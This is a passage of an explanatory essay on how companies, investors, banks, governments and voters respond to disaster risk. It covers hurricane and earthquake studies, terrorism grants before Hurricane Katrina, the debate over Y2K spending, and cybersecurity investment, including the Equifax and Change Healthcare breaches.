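Another possibility is that the hurricanes affected the neighborhood companies, such as by disrupting suppliers or sending reconstruction work their way. Dessaint and Matray found no significant change in these companies' sales, profit margins or investment. Their share prices didn't react when a hurricane struck, while those of companies in the disaster zone fell. The result held when Dessaint and Matray left out companies with a major customer or supplier in the disaster zone. Companies that were vulnerable to hurricanes but an average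 of 444 miles from the one that struck also raised their cash, by about 0.7 percentage points of assets.

Dessaint and Matray's earthquake result is the hardest to explain away. They studied how 1,191 American companies headquartered in places where people often feel tremors responded to 11 extremely violent earthquakes outside the United States. These companies also temporarily increased their cash holdings, compared with similar companies elsewhere in the country. An earthquake overseas was unlikely to have disrupted their business, and it provided no information about the earthquake risk at their own offices.

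### Investors and lenders

Professional investors seem to make a similar mistake. Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, compared fund managers based near a disaster with those far away, who could all buy the same shares in companies inside the disaster zone. The nearby managers held much less of these shares, and this aversion shrank with time and with distance from the disaster. Some of the companies were in real trouble, so avoiding them might have been wise, but that doesn't by itself explain why nearby managers avoided them more.

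*How Professional Money Managers Can Assess Climate Risk More Judiciously* (Alok, 2025) reports that the shares nearby managers avoided later beat the ones they favored, which suggests that these managers weren't acting on better information. Managers who had lived through earlier disasters reacted less, much like the companies on their third near miss.

Fich and Xu (2025), in *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, examined 357,649 votes on environmental proposals and found that mutual funds in areas a hurricane had just hit became more likely to support such proposals at companies the hurricane had not affected.

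Banks might do better, since assessing risk is their business. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do Banks Overreact to Disaster Risk?*, tested this with 32,446 corporate loans from 1987 to 2017 and 40 disasters that each caused more than $1 billion in damage. They compared what each bank charged companies that made most of their sales next to a disaster area with what it charged other companies that year.

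In the two years after a disaster, neighboring companies paid a loan spread (the interest charged above a benchmark rate) about 13 basis points, or 0.13 percentage points, higher. The average spread was 209 basis points. A finer breakdown shows that the increase faded within a year. Companies that the disaster had damaged paid a similar amount extra, so the banks apparently treated both groups much the same.

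The extra charge came from disasters with heavy news coverage, and Huang and colleagues found no significant effect for the least covered quarter of disasters. The charge was weaker on loans shared by many banks and strongest on loans from a single lender. Huang and colleagues suggest that deciding as a group dampens the bias, which fits the hint about committees in the hurricane study. But small companies with few other sources of funding also paid most of the increase, so weak bargaining power could explain part of the pattern.

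A bank that knew the risk hadn't changed could still have charged more to a borrower whose managers were anxious to raise cash, so the banks themselves may not have been frightened. The increase in what banks charged remained when Huang and colleagues accounted for managers' stated worries about disasters, but they acknowledge that their measures of worry are noisy.

### Terrorism money before Hurricane Katrina

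The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 provided much more new information about risk than a hurricane in the next county would. They showed that a group could kill thousands of people in American cities, so it made sense for the government to spend much more on preventing another attack. It is harder to tell whether preparation for other disasters suffered.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this question in *Homeland Security*, published in July 2005. It reported that the Department of Homeland Security had awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion for first responders over four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism. In April 2005, GAO testified that one office in the department had awarded about $10.5 billion in first-responder grants, most of it through two programs. The July report found that both programs had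 focused largely on terrorism.

The department's planning also focused on terrorism. It was based on 15 imagined emergencies: 12 terrorist attacks, an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, were not included.

This list is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Officials told GAO that the White House council behind it had left out emergencies for which responders already had well-tested plans. This is a sound reason under the marginal rule, since another plan for a familiar flood might add little. They also said that the scenarios were used to work out what skills responders needed, not to rank the dangers. Of the 36 resulting skills, 30, including search and rescue, were useful in both kinds of disaster. The department had also focused on how bad each event would be because it couldn't estimate how likely terrorist attacks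 were.

The responders themselves were less satisfied. GAO interviewed 69 local departments, as well as state officials, in ten states. Many complained that the grants concentrated too heavily on terrorism, and they wanted equipment they could also use in the emergencies they faced more often. GAO hadn't chosen the local departments at random, and grant recipients usually want fewer conditions. Still, the responders were well placed to know what they lacked. The federal department later encouraged using equipment for both purposes.

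A sharp rise in spending on one risk doesn't prove that another was neglected, because total spending may have grown. To test whether natural hazards lost funding, we need to know how much was spent on them. Healy and Malhotra (2009) calculated this from federal records in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. The table shows their figures per person, adjusted for inflation, for the three fiscal years before each presidential election.

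| Federal spending per person | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | $5.00 | $7.20 | $37.42 | $34.50 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness, without firefighting grants | $1.41 | $1.00 | $1.11 | $1.59 | $0.53 |
| Preparedness, with firefighting grants | $1.41 | $1.02 | $1.22 | $1.75 | $3.55 |

Preparedness spending fell by two-thirds between the last two elections in the study if firefighting grants are excluded, but doubled if they are included. Healy and Malhotra attribute the drop to the new priority on terrorism. Most of the grants came from the office in charge of preparing for terrorism, but much of what fire departments bought with them would also be useful in a flood or an earthquake. Whether the country became less prepared for natural disasters therefore depends partly on how one classifies that equipment.

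Some of the decline also had causes other than the attacks. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, ran a program called Project Impact, which gave communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for local hazards. President George W. Bush's new administration cancelled it in February 2001, seven months before September 11.

GAO released its July report on August 11, 2005. Two weeks later, Hurricane Katrina reached the US mainland, where it killed about 1,500 people and caused $108 billion in damage. The government's slow and disorganized response became a scandal. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) argued that the complaints GAO had collected might have predicted that response.

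The complaints are fair, but they don't establish that the focus on terrorism caused the failure. The department's planners had included a major hurricane among the three natural disasters on their list. New Orleans flooded because its levees failed, and that problem was much older. Healy and Malhotra recount that the federal government expanded its work on the city's flood defenses after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, mostly because of delays before 2001, so the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit.

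### Do voters reward prevention?

Repenning and Sterman's engineer complained that nobody gets credit for fixing problems that never happened. Healy and Malhotra tested whether this holds for presidents. Across more than 3,000 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they examined how the vote share of the president's party varied with federal spending in each county over the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They also controlled for lasting differences between counties and the national mood in each election.

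Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra tested explanations for why voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending. Short memory doesn't seem to be the reason, since preparedness spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as earlier spending. Voters also don't seem to have just overlooked small projects, since large ones didn't win votes either. The clearest difference was that relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore be rewarding direct payments more than relief itself. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the study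 can't show whether voters would reward prevention money paid directly to them.

Gasper and Reeves (2011) take a more favorable view of voters. They found that in elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006, voters punished leaders for severe weather damage but responded far more to what officials did about it. Voters were paying attention to officials' actions, but still to those taken after the disaster.

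The electoral incentive matters because prevention seems to save much more than it costs. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49.4 million, or about $7.37 per dollar within one cycle. They value each dollar's total future savings at about $15, assuming a 4% interest rate and preparedness measures that lose 6% of their effectiveness each year.

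The $15 figure is imprecise. The standard error that Healy and Malhotra report implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the savings in a single cycle, so prevention probably paid for itself. The $15 is also an average over everything the government built. Healy and Malhotra point out that if officials do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less, and how best to divide a budget depends on what the next dollar would save.

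A catastrophe can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Healy and Malhotra attribute the drop to the issue becoming less salient. That surely explains some of it, but the later question allowed one answer instead of two, and repair work had continued between the surveys.

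Katrina also changed minds in California, far from the hurricane's path. In January 2005, experts had called the weak levees of the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but no large-scale work followed. In November 2006, after a campaign that invoked New Orleans, 64% of voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The hurricane provided no new information about California's rivers, so by Dessaint and Matray's standard voters were reacting to salience. Still, their vote put money toward a danger that experts had already identified and the state had neglected.

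## Did organizations overspend on the year 2000 computer bug?

Californians voted for flood control after watching New Orleans flood, but in the late 1990s organizations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for a computer disaster that nobody had ever seen. When January 1, 2000 passed quietly, some people concluded that the work had succeeded and others that it had been pointless.

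### A simple fault in millions of programs

The year 2000 (Y2K) bug, or millennium bug, came from storing years as two digits. For someone born in 1960, a program that subtracted the birth year from the current year would correctly give an age of 39 in 1999 (99 − 60), but −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, traces the habit to the 1960s, when programmers kept data on punched cards, storage was expensive and few expected their programs to last until 2000. The fault had already caused some trouble by 1992, when a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer had her birth year as "88".

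Before repairing anything, a company had to find out what computer equipment it owned. Thomas, a software engineer who led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Programmers then searched the code for dates, or set the clock forward to see what broke. The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits, which meant changing programs, files and connected systems together. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits but had the program interpret, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Many companies replaced the whole system instead.

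Most of these faults were minor, but many could occur at the same time. A company whose computer breaks down can normally switch to a backup or buy from another supplier, but that wouldn't help if the backup and the supplier had the same fault. People feared that failures in banks, telephone networks and power grids would trigger one another, and that chips embedded in elevators and aircraft would stop working. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that it could not predict what would happen because "the data simply does not exist".

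The bug therefore falls partly on each side of the usual criticism. The fault was a mundane risk, the feared cascade was vivid, complex and unprecedented, and the same repair guarded against both. Fear of the cascade can't explain all the spending. Before 2000, the US Department of Commerce forecast that the bug would not affect the country's total output for long.

Nobody knows exactly what the work cost. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a *Newsweek* journalist's worldwide figure of $500 billion. John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, thought $200 billion was more realistic. He explains in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that he started from an estimate of $100 billion for the United States and assumed this was close to half the world's total.

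Companies took some of the money for Y2K from other computer work. ESJ's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998) reported that the research firm IDC expected Y2K to take about 3% of the world's spending on information technology. IDC found that companies were paying for it by deferring other projects and cutting costs elsewhere. However, Koskinen said most large companies' technology budgets had risen, so it isn't clear how much other work Y2K spending displaced. It also isn't clear whether the deferred projects included any safety work.

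### The argument that most of the money was wasted

The best-known case against the spending comes from the Australian economist John Quiggin, who argued in newspaper columns before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) accepted that organizations should repair a few critical systems in advance. For everything else he recommended *fix on failure*, which means repairing a system only after it goes wrong, as organizations do with most bugs.

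Quiggin argued that society already copes with unreliable computers. Where a failure would be intolerable, engineers usually add an independent backup or a safe default, such as a railroad crossing gate that drops when the power goes off. He also thought it very unlikely that embedded chips relied on the date. Changing a battery would reset the date, so a device that needed the correct date would have failed long before 2000.

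Quiggin's main evidence is that countries and businesses that did little to prepare mostly avoided trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and countries in Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. Western governments advised their citizens not to travel to some of these countries and planned to withdraw embassy staff. None of the countries suffered serious failures. Officials also worried about American small businesses, but few of those businesses reported trouble. The US government's final report on the bug cited surveys in which over 70% of companies had experienced Y2K glitches before January 1, 2000, nearly all without the public noticing. Quiggin took this to mean that most small businesses had successfully waited for systems to fail and then fixed them.

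He also argued that organizations could have known this in time. The consultancy Gartner, which sold advice about the bug, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, because many programs look ahead and many organizations start their financial year early. It expected only 10% on January 1, 2000, and 55% later that year. By that estimate, about twice as many failures would occur from January 1 onward as in 1999. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the estimate implied that none would fail in 2000 either.

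This is good evidence against a worldwide collapse, but weaker evidence against a handful of serious failures. If such failures struck independently and Gartner's percentages were right, seeing none in 1999 would still be consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with about five in 2000. Thomas also notes that most companies had aimed to finish their repairs by December 1998, so 1999 was partly a test of systems that programmers had already fixed. There was also some disruption in the last days of 1999, when British card machines that checked four working days ahead began rejecting valid cards, and shops claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

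### What the repairers found

Engineers reply that they found real faults in important systems. Thomas lists a British anti-aircraft missile that would not have fired and ships that would have lost steering control. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reported that Britain's defense ministry had identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. It also reported that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work. Los Angeles County told Koskinen's council that about 60% of its systems would have stopped.

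Long lists of faults don't show whether organizations overspent, because they don't show how much harm each fault would have done. When a Swedish nuclear plant set its clocks forward in 1998, the computers failed to recognize the date and shut the reactor down. That would have been expensive, but it was also an example of the safe default that Quiggin described. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. Only 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a fault. Still, Kraft would have had to stop any affected production line and destroy food that might be undercooked.

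A few organizations did estimate the harm. Britain's tax authority spent £30 million on the bug, and the UK Government calculated that dealing with a failure of the authority's main collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper figure, the repair was worth making if the chance of failure without it was more than 10%. A chance that high seems plausible for a system full of dates in an organization with a lot of old code.

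Fix on failure also depends on somebody noticing the failure. A New York video store that billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years could correct the mistake at once. But in nine British hospitals, a computer began calculating pregnant women's ages wrongly in January 2000, and more than 150 women received incorrect Down's syndrome test results. Some women at high risk were told that they needed no further testing. Thomas reports that nobody found the fault until a health worker in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

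Waiting to fix systems until they fail also works only if repairs are quick enough. Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs that federal agencies had started coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems as fast as they could in mid-1999. A large bank that waited for its accounts to fail would have faced years of repairs with its business stopped, while competing with every other bank for the same programmers. Experience with ordinary bugs is a poor guide here because those bugs don't all appear in the same week.

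Some of the preventive work caused damage. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a faulty Y2K fix. Thomas also describes an Australian utility whose hastily installed replacement system could not issue accurate bills. The company ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

### What the low spenders can and can't show

Defenders of the spending have several explanations for why countries that did little to prepare had few problems. The simplest is that these countries had fewer computers to fail. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, since old code was the problem. Koskinen answers that much of the equipment in developing countries was older still, and that many power and telephone systems there were analog and didn't use dates at all. This explains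 why poor countries had few problems, but it doesn't explain why Italy did.

Another explanation is that late starters used other people's work. In 1996, repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4. Instead, automated tools became so good that the price fell to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations. Late starters could also skip systems that others had found to be safe. Koskinen recalls that it took about a year of testing to establish that elevators were safe, and after that nobody else had to check.

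Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia didn't wait too. Waiting might well have been the best choice for a single country or a small company. But somebody had to build the tools and test the elevators, and the largest organizations could not have finished in time if they had started in 1999.

Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. Using IDC's figures, the Cooperation Center divided each country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much technology it had. Thomas quotes the results as $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela, so by this measure Italy spent about half as much as the United States.

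However, the comparison covers only 1999, and the Americans had started work years earlier. Using the same number of lines, the estimated $100 billion for the whole American effort comes to about $580 per line. If nearly all of Italy's spending came in 1999, the United States spent roughly six times as much per line. Italy therefore still poses a problem for the view that the full American effort was necessary, although it doesn't show what would have happened without any preparation.

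Bulgaria comes closer to such a test. The Cooperation Center put its spending at $2 per line, against $318 in Sweden. But Bulgaria differed from Sweden in so many other ways that its quiet New Year is weak evidence of what Sweden needed. IDC relied on such comparisons when it estimated that the world had overspent by $70 billion. In Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers*, the head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had based its conclusion on Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology. Even if IDC was right, $70 billion is about a fifth of the $320 billion it thought the world had spent, far from Quiggin's "most".

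Some failures also went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had described incidents there. Companies had no reason to publicize their mistakes. The low number of reported failures is therefore weaker evidence that the bug was harmless. But a failure that a company can fix before anyone hears about it is the kind for which Quiggin recommended waiting, so underreporting helps his case at least as much as it hurts it.

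American small businesses make a better comparison than foreign countries because they used the same software suppliers as larger American companies and worked under the same laws. Many did little to prepare and still avoided serious problems. Britain's small firms don't offer a second test because the government rated 86% of them as ready or on course by October 1999.

The two sides nearly agree about small organizations. Koskinen accepted that many of them had coped with last-minute repairs. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin conceded that the work had succeeded for large organizations whose critical systems needed correct dates. He still objected that a government body that mainly produced reports, and on whose board he sat, had checked its microwave ovens. The two sides still disagree about everything in between, such as the less important systems of large organizations, and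 nobody has worked out how much of the money was spent on these.

### Why hardly anyone argued for spending less

Quiggin thinks the spending is explained by asymmetric blame rather than by consultants' lobbying, although consultants profited from it. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little thanks for saving money, but might lose her job if anything broke. A manager who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because she could credit a quiet New Year to the checks. Managers might therefore have spent too much even if they judged the danger correctly.

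Koskinen defended the spending, but he described the same incentive. If a company had suffered a major failure in January 2000, he said, its head could not have replied, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." Umpleby describes the manager of a large British Y2K project who expected the effects to be small but kept this from his worried superiors because he needed their support to get changes made.

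The bug had a name, a date and wide publicity, so particular people would have been blamed for a failure. The incentive was the reverse in Repenning and Sterman's factories, where prevention got no credit and managers neglected it. Thomas recalls that by 1997 most audit firms had told clients to certify their critical systems if they wanted their accounts approved. An ordinary maintenance backlog has no such deadline. Phillimore and Davison point out in *A precautionary tale* that the corporations and governments that championed early action on Y2K routinely opposed precautionary policies on environmental dangers such as global warming.

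Quiggin adds that lawsuits made the asymmetry worse. Jurors could understand the fault, and a complete repair was possible, so a company that skipped the repair would almost certainly have lost in court. He thinks this helps explain why English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily, reacted most strongly. The spending figures don't fit that explanation well. Sweden spent more per telephone line than the United States, and the central government of the Netherlands spent £570 million while Britain's spent £380 million. Dependence on computers seems to explain the differences between rich countries better than fear of lawsuits, though managers can fear blame even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

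A better sign of overspending is how organizations reacted to good news. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 reduced that estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Under the marginal rule, organizations should then have moved effort away from chips. Yet Guenier wrote in *Y2K aftermath* that he knew of no major organization that had scaled down its project as it learned more. He had no reason to invent this, since he ran Taskforce 2000, a British group that had campaigned for action on the bug. However, organizations had already spent most of the money by the time the news about chips arrived.

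### What else the money bought

Year 2000 work could leave an organization better off even if it prevented no failures. Many organizations made their first full list of their computer systems and found some they could do without. One region of Britain's customs service cut its local administrative systems by almost 60%. Companies also wrote and rehearsed plans for operating without power or a key supplier, which are useful in other emergencies.

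Much of the spending went on new equipment that organizations would have bought anyway. Koskinen says many companies were due to replace their old systems within two or three years and just did it sooner. If a company spends $10 million on a new system three years early, at 5% interest, buying early costs it about $1.4 million, and the rest is ordinary investment. Totals such as $500 billion therefore overstate both what the bug cost and how much organizations could have wasted on it.

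Investors don't seem to have regarded the money as wasted. Anderson, Banker and Ravindran (2006), in *Value implications of investments in information technology*, found that among the 1,000 largest US companies, those that spent more on Y2K were worth more on average. The link was strongest in industries that computers were transforming, where companies that spent more also tended to earn more later. The spending may not have caused these gains, because well-run companies may have spent more to begin with. If it did cause them, they came from better computers, which companies could have bought without a scare, so the result doesn't show that the bug was dangerous.

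### Why success looks like a false alarm

The BBC's retrospective *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* quotes a critic who compared the officials to a man selling tiger repellent on a London shopping street, none of whose customers has been hurt by a tiger. Guenier instead compared the spending to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because the house is still standing. But insurance can still cost too much. A homeowner can compare the premium with how often houses burn down, while there were no such figures for Y2K, and Guenier notes that insurers would hardly sell cover at any price.

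A quiet New Year is weak evidence that organizations overspent, because it was likely whether the bug was serious and repairs worked or the bug was never serious. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the bug would have caused major disruption if left alone, and that thorough repair prevents such disruption 95% of the time. After a quiet New Year in a country that repaired everything, her estimate should fall only from 50% to about 49%.

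She would learn much more from a quiet New Year in a country that repaired nothing. If a serious bug had an 80% chance of disrupting that country, her estimate of the probability that the bug was serious should fall to 17%. If the chance of disruption was only 20%, because the country had few computers or had used other people's patches, her estimate should fall only to 44%. Much of the argument therefore depends on what Italy and Bulgaria actually did.

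Organizations could have collected better evidence at the time. When programmers set a clock forward and something broke, they could have recorded what the fault would have done in real use, how soon someone would have noticed and how long the repair would have taken. The Cooperation Center complained that people too often failed to ask "So what?" when they heard that a system wasn't ready. For equipment with embedded chips, "failure" often meant a wrong date in a report, with no interruption to the electricity supply.

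A company with hundreds of similar offices could also have run an experiment. It could have repaired the less important systems in a random half of the offices, fixed those in the other half only when they failed, and compared the total costs in 2000. Governments could have surveyed companies afterward, promising not to name them.

Quiggin says that nobody seriously studied whether the money had been well spent. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and its government's 17-page account of the program did not compare the costs with the benefits. Quiggin's proposed remedies include official skeptics and routine evaluation after the event.

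## Does cybersecurity spending follow the attacks that cause losses?

Criminals and spies break into companies' computers every day, so security teams, unlike the people who prepared for the year 2000 computer bug, have a long record of real failures to learn from. People in the field often complain that companies buy protection against highly skilled hackers while leaving old software unpatched and logins poorly protected.

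### How break-ins start

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. A breach here means a confirmed case of someone obtaining data without permission. *M-Trends 2026* covers the intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The table shows how attackers first got in.

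| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| A stolen login | 13% | 9% |
| Impersonating someone in a live exchange | 6% | 11% (voice only) |
| Access that another attacker had already gained | No figure | 10% |

Neither dataset is a random sample. Verizon pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police and insurers, and adds attacks that became public. A case appears only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor recorded enough detail. Verizon says that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, may be overrepresented because so many samples are available. Mandiant's figures cover only its own cases in which it could identify how the attackers got in.

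Both datasets probably undercount stolen logins. SANS, a security training organization, points out that investigators often see only a remote connection with a working password, which doesn't prove that anyone stole it. Verizon's 13% also covers only breaches that began with a stolen login. Attackers used stolen logins at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method Verizon compared.

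Verizon's column leaves out breaches caused by employees' mistakes, which make up about 8% of the total. One of the most common mistakes is misconfiguration, such as putting a database online without restricting who can open it. The true share of breaches involving misconfiguration is probably higher, because a break-in through an account that lacks a second login step counts as a stolen login.

The complaint about unrepaired software is strongest if the flaws were old. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists flaws that attackers have used. Verizon found signs of recent attacks on 991 of them, and attackers targeted nearly half of those almost every day. About 80% of the flaws attacked that often dated from before 2024, so companies had plenty of time to install the repair (the *patch*). But the three flaws Mandiant encountered most often, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft,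 were *zero-days*, which attackers exploit before a patch exists.

These findings are compatible because Verizon's figure includes failed attempts, while Mandiant investigates intrusions. Patching also helps against a flaw that was first exploited as a zero-day. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the patch came out, and six more used it afterward.

Insurers' data gives a better idea of what the attacks cost. Hijacked email accounts and fraudulent money transfers made up 58% of claims in Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). Ransomware claims were the most expensive of the common types, averaging £202,000 against £87,000 for all claims, according to Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026). The insurer At-Bay traced 87% of its ransomware claims to remote-access services, as Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud,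 and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026) reported. These figures cover only losses that the insurers' customers claimed for.

### How security chiefs choose what to fund

Moore, Dynes and Chang interviewed 40 executives, mostly heads of security at large organizations, for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015). IBM paid for the study and recruited most of the participants, so the sample may lean toward companies that already took security seriously. Moore and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

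News coverage had a clear effect on total budgets. Among the participants, 88% said their budget had grown. Most of those who explained why top management supported them mentioned widely reported breaches, especially one at the health insurer Anthem. One security chief, whose budget had nearly doubled, couldn't remember a request being refused and credited "the hype".

News had less influence on how they divided the money. When Moore and colleagues asked participants to rank their three main ways of setting priorities, industry best practices and formal frameworks took the top two places. Frameworks are structured lists of risks and controls, such as those from the US standards agency NIST. Past attacks on the participant's own company came third. Quantitative measures such as return on investment came fourth, but most people who chose them ranked them last of their three. Peers' practices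 came last overall, although participants valued peers' opinions highly when choosing between products.

If this pattern is general, a vivid breach may help pay for routine work, because a frightened board approves a larger budget and the security chief spends it on a checklist that includes patching and login controls. But completing the checklist could become the goal. Moore and colleagues found much more attention to whether controls were in place than to whether they reduced losses. One security chief's team often ignored the ten highest risks in its framework and worked on the eleventh, which it considered the most important.

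Participants judged other companies more harshly than their own. While 46% thought their own organization spent about the right amount, only 7% thought the same of their peers, and 29% volunteered that their peers spent money in the wrong places. These judgments can't all be right, and few participants had measured results that could show which ones were.

Boards can also redirect attention. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, found that directors without expertise often responded to an incident in the news by asking, "Could that happen to us?" That question can be useful if it leads someone to check for the same weakness. In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to raid customers' accounts at the data-storage company Snowflake. Verizon later found that 14% of organizations had a Snowflake administrator account without a second login step, compared with 37%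 on cloud infrastructure services. Verizon suspects that Snowflake's customers learned from the raids, but it gives no figure from before the raids.

Staff training seems to lag behind the attacks. Companies routinely send employees fake phishing emails and count how many click. Verizon obtained results from 8,395 of these email campaigns but only 35 that used phone calls or text messages, and it had trouble finding companies that ran phone or text tests. Yet Mandiant traced almost twice as many intrusions to voice phishing as to email phishing. Employees fell for the phone and text tests more often, at a median rate of about 2% compared with 1.4% for email, though 35 campaigns are too few to be sure of the difference.

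### Equifax and the patch nobody installed

On March 7, 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw and released a patch. Equifax, an American credit bureau, used Struts on the website where people disputed errors in their credit records. According to the House Oversight Committee's report *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the security team emailed more than 400 people on March 9, telling whoever was responsible for Struts to patch it within 48 hours, but nobody patched the dispute site. Attackers entered on May 13, stayed for 76 days and took data on about 148 million people.

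Equifax had a free patch and a deadline, but the instruction to install it never reached anyone who would act on it. A Senate subcommittee's report, *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (2019), found that the developer who knew the vulnerable site used Struts wasn't on the mailing list. The developer's manager was, but didn't forward the message. Equifax had no complete inventory of its systems, so the security team couldn't look up which ones needed the patch, and its scans missed the site.

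Equifax already knew its patching was poor. A 2015 internal audit had found a backlog of more than 8,500 unpatched flaws and a process that ran on an "honor system", and the company never did a follow-up audit. Lack of money doesn't seem to be the main explanation, since Richard Smith, the former chief executive, told Congress that Equifax had spent close to $250 million on security in three years.

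### Change Healthcare and the missing second step

Change Healthcare, which handles payments and claims for much of the American medical system, was breached by an even simpler attack. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company UnitedHealth Group, described it in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee in May 2024. On February 12, criminals used a stolen login to enter a portal that employees used to reach their desktops remotely. The portal didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Nine days later, the criminals launched ransomware.

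UnitedHealth shut down Change's systems, which left many hospitals and pharmacies unable to process claims, and paid a $22 million ransom. It later told the government that the breach had affected about 193 million people, and it put the cost for 2024 at about $3 billion.

UnitedHealth's policy already required a second login step on systems reachable from the internet, but 16 months after it bought Change in October 2022, nobody had made sure that the policy covered the portal. UnitedHealth was still upgrading Change's technology at that point. Witty told senators that the company was still trying to find out why the portal lacked this protection.

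The gap was common. The security consultancy S-RM found that remote access with a single login step was the main way into the companies it helped, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). But because such gaps are common, most companies with one probably won't suffer a disaster on this scale in any given year. Equifax and Change Healthcare show how an organization can miss a simple repair, but we can't use them to estimate how much the average repair is worth.

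### How much do basic controls help?

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organizations that have five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on who can access what, and defenses against malicious software. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reported that certified organizations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. In a speech published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK minister presented this figure as proof that the scheme works.

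The comparison doesn't prove that the controls reduced claims, because careful organizations are more likely to get certified and would probably have had fewer claims anyway. But for this to explain the whole gap, certified organizations would need to have been 12.5 times safer than the others to begin with. If they were three times safer, the controls would still have cut their claims by 76%. The comparison also comes from the insurer whose policy is bundled with certification. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation report* (2024), an earlier estimate of 80% fewer claims compared organizations with the same policy. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the two groups equally careful.

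Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), published by the UK government, surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme, and 80% agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. This is the opinion of people who had chosen to pay for the scheme, so it adds little to the claims data.

A better test comes from the wealth manager St. James's Place, which required its partner firms to get certified. Incidents fell by about 80%, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*. The requirement removes most of the self-selection, but this is still a before-and-after comparison from one network of firms, and other things may have changed at the same time.

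The Record reported in 2024 that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations, or less than 1%, were certified under the scheme. Some of the rest may have the same protections without the certificate.

### Covering every machine

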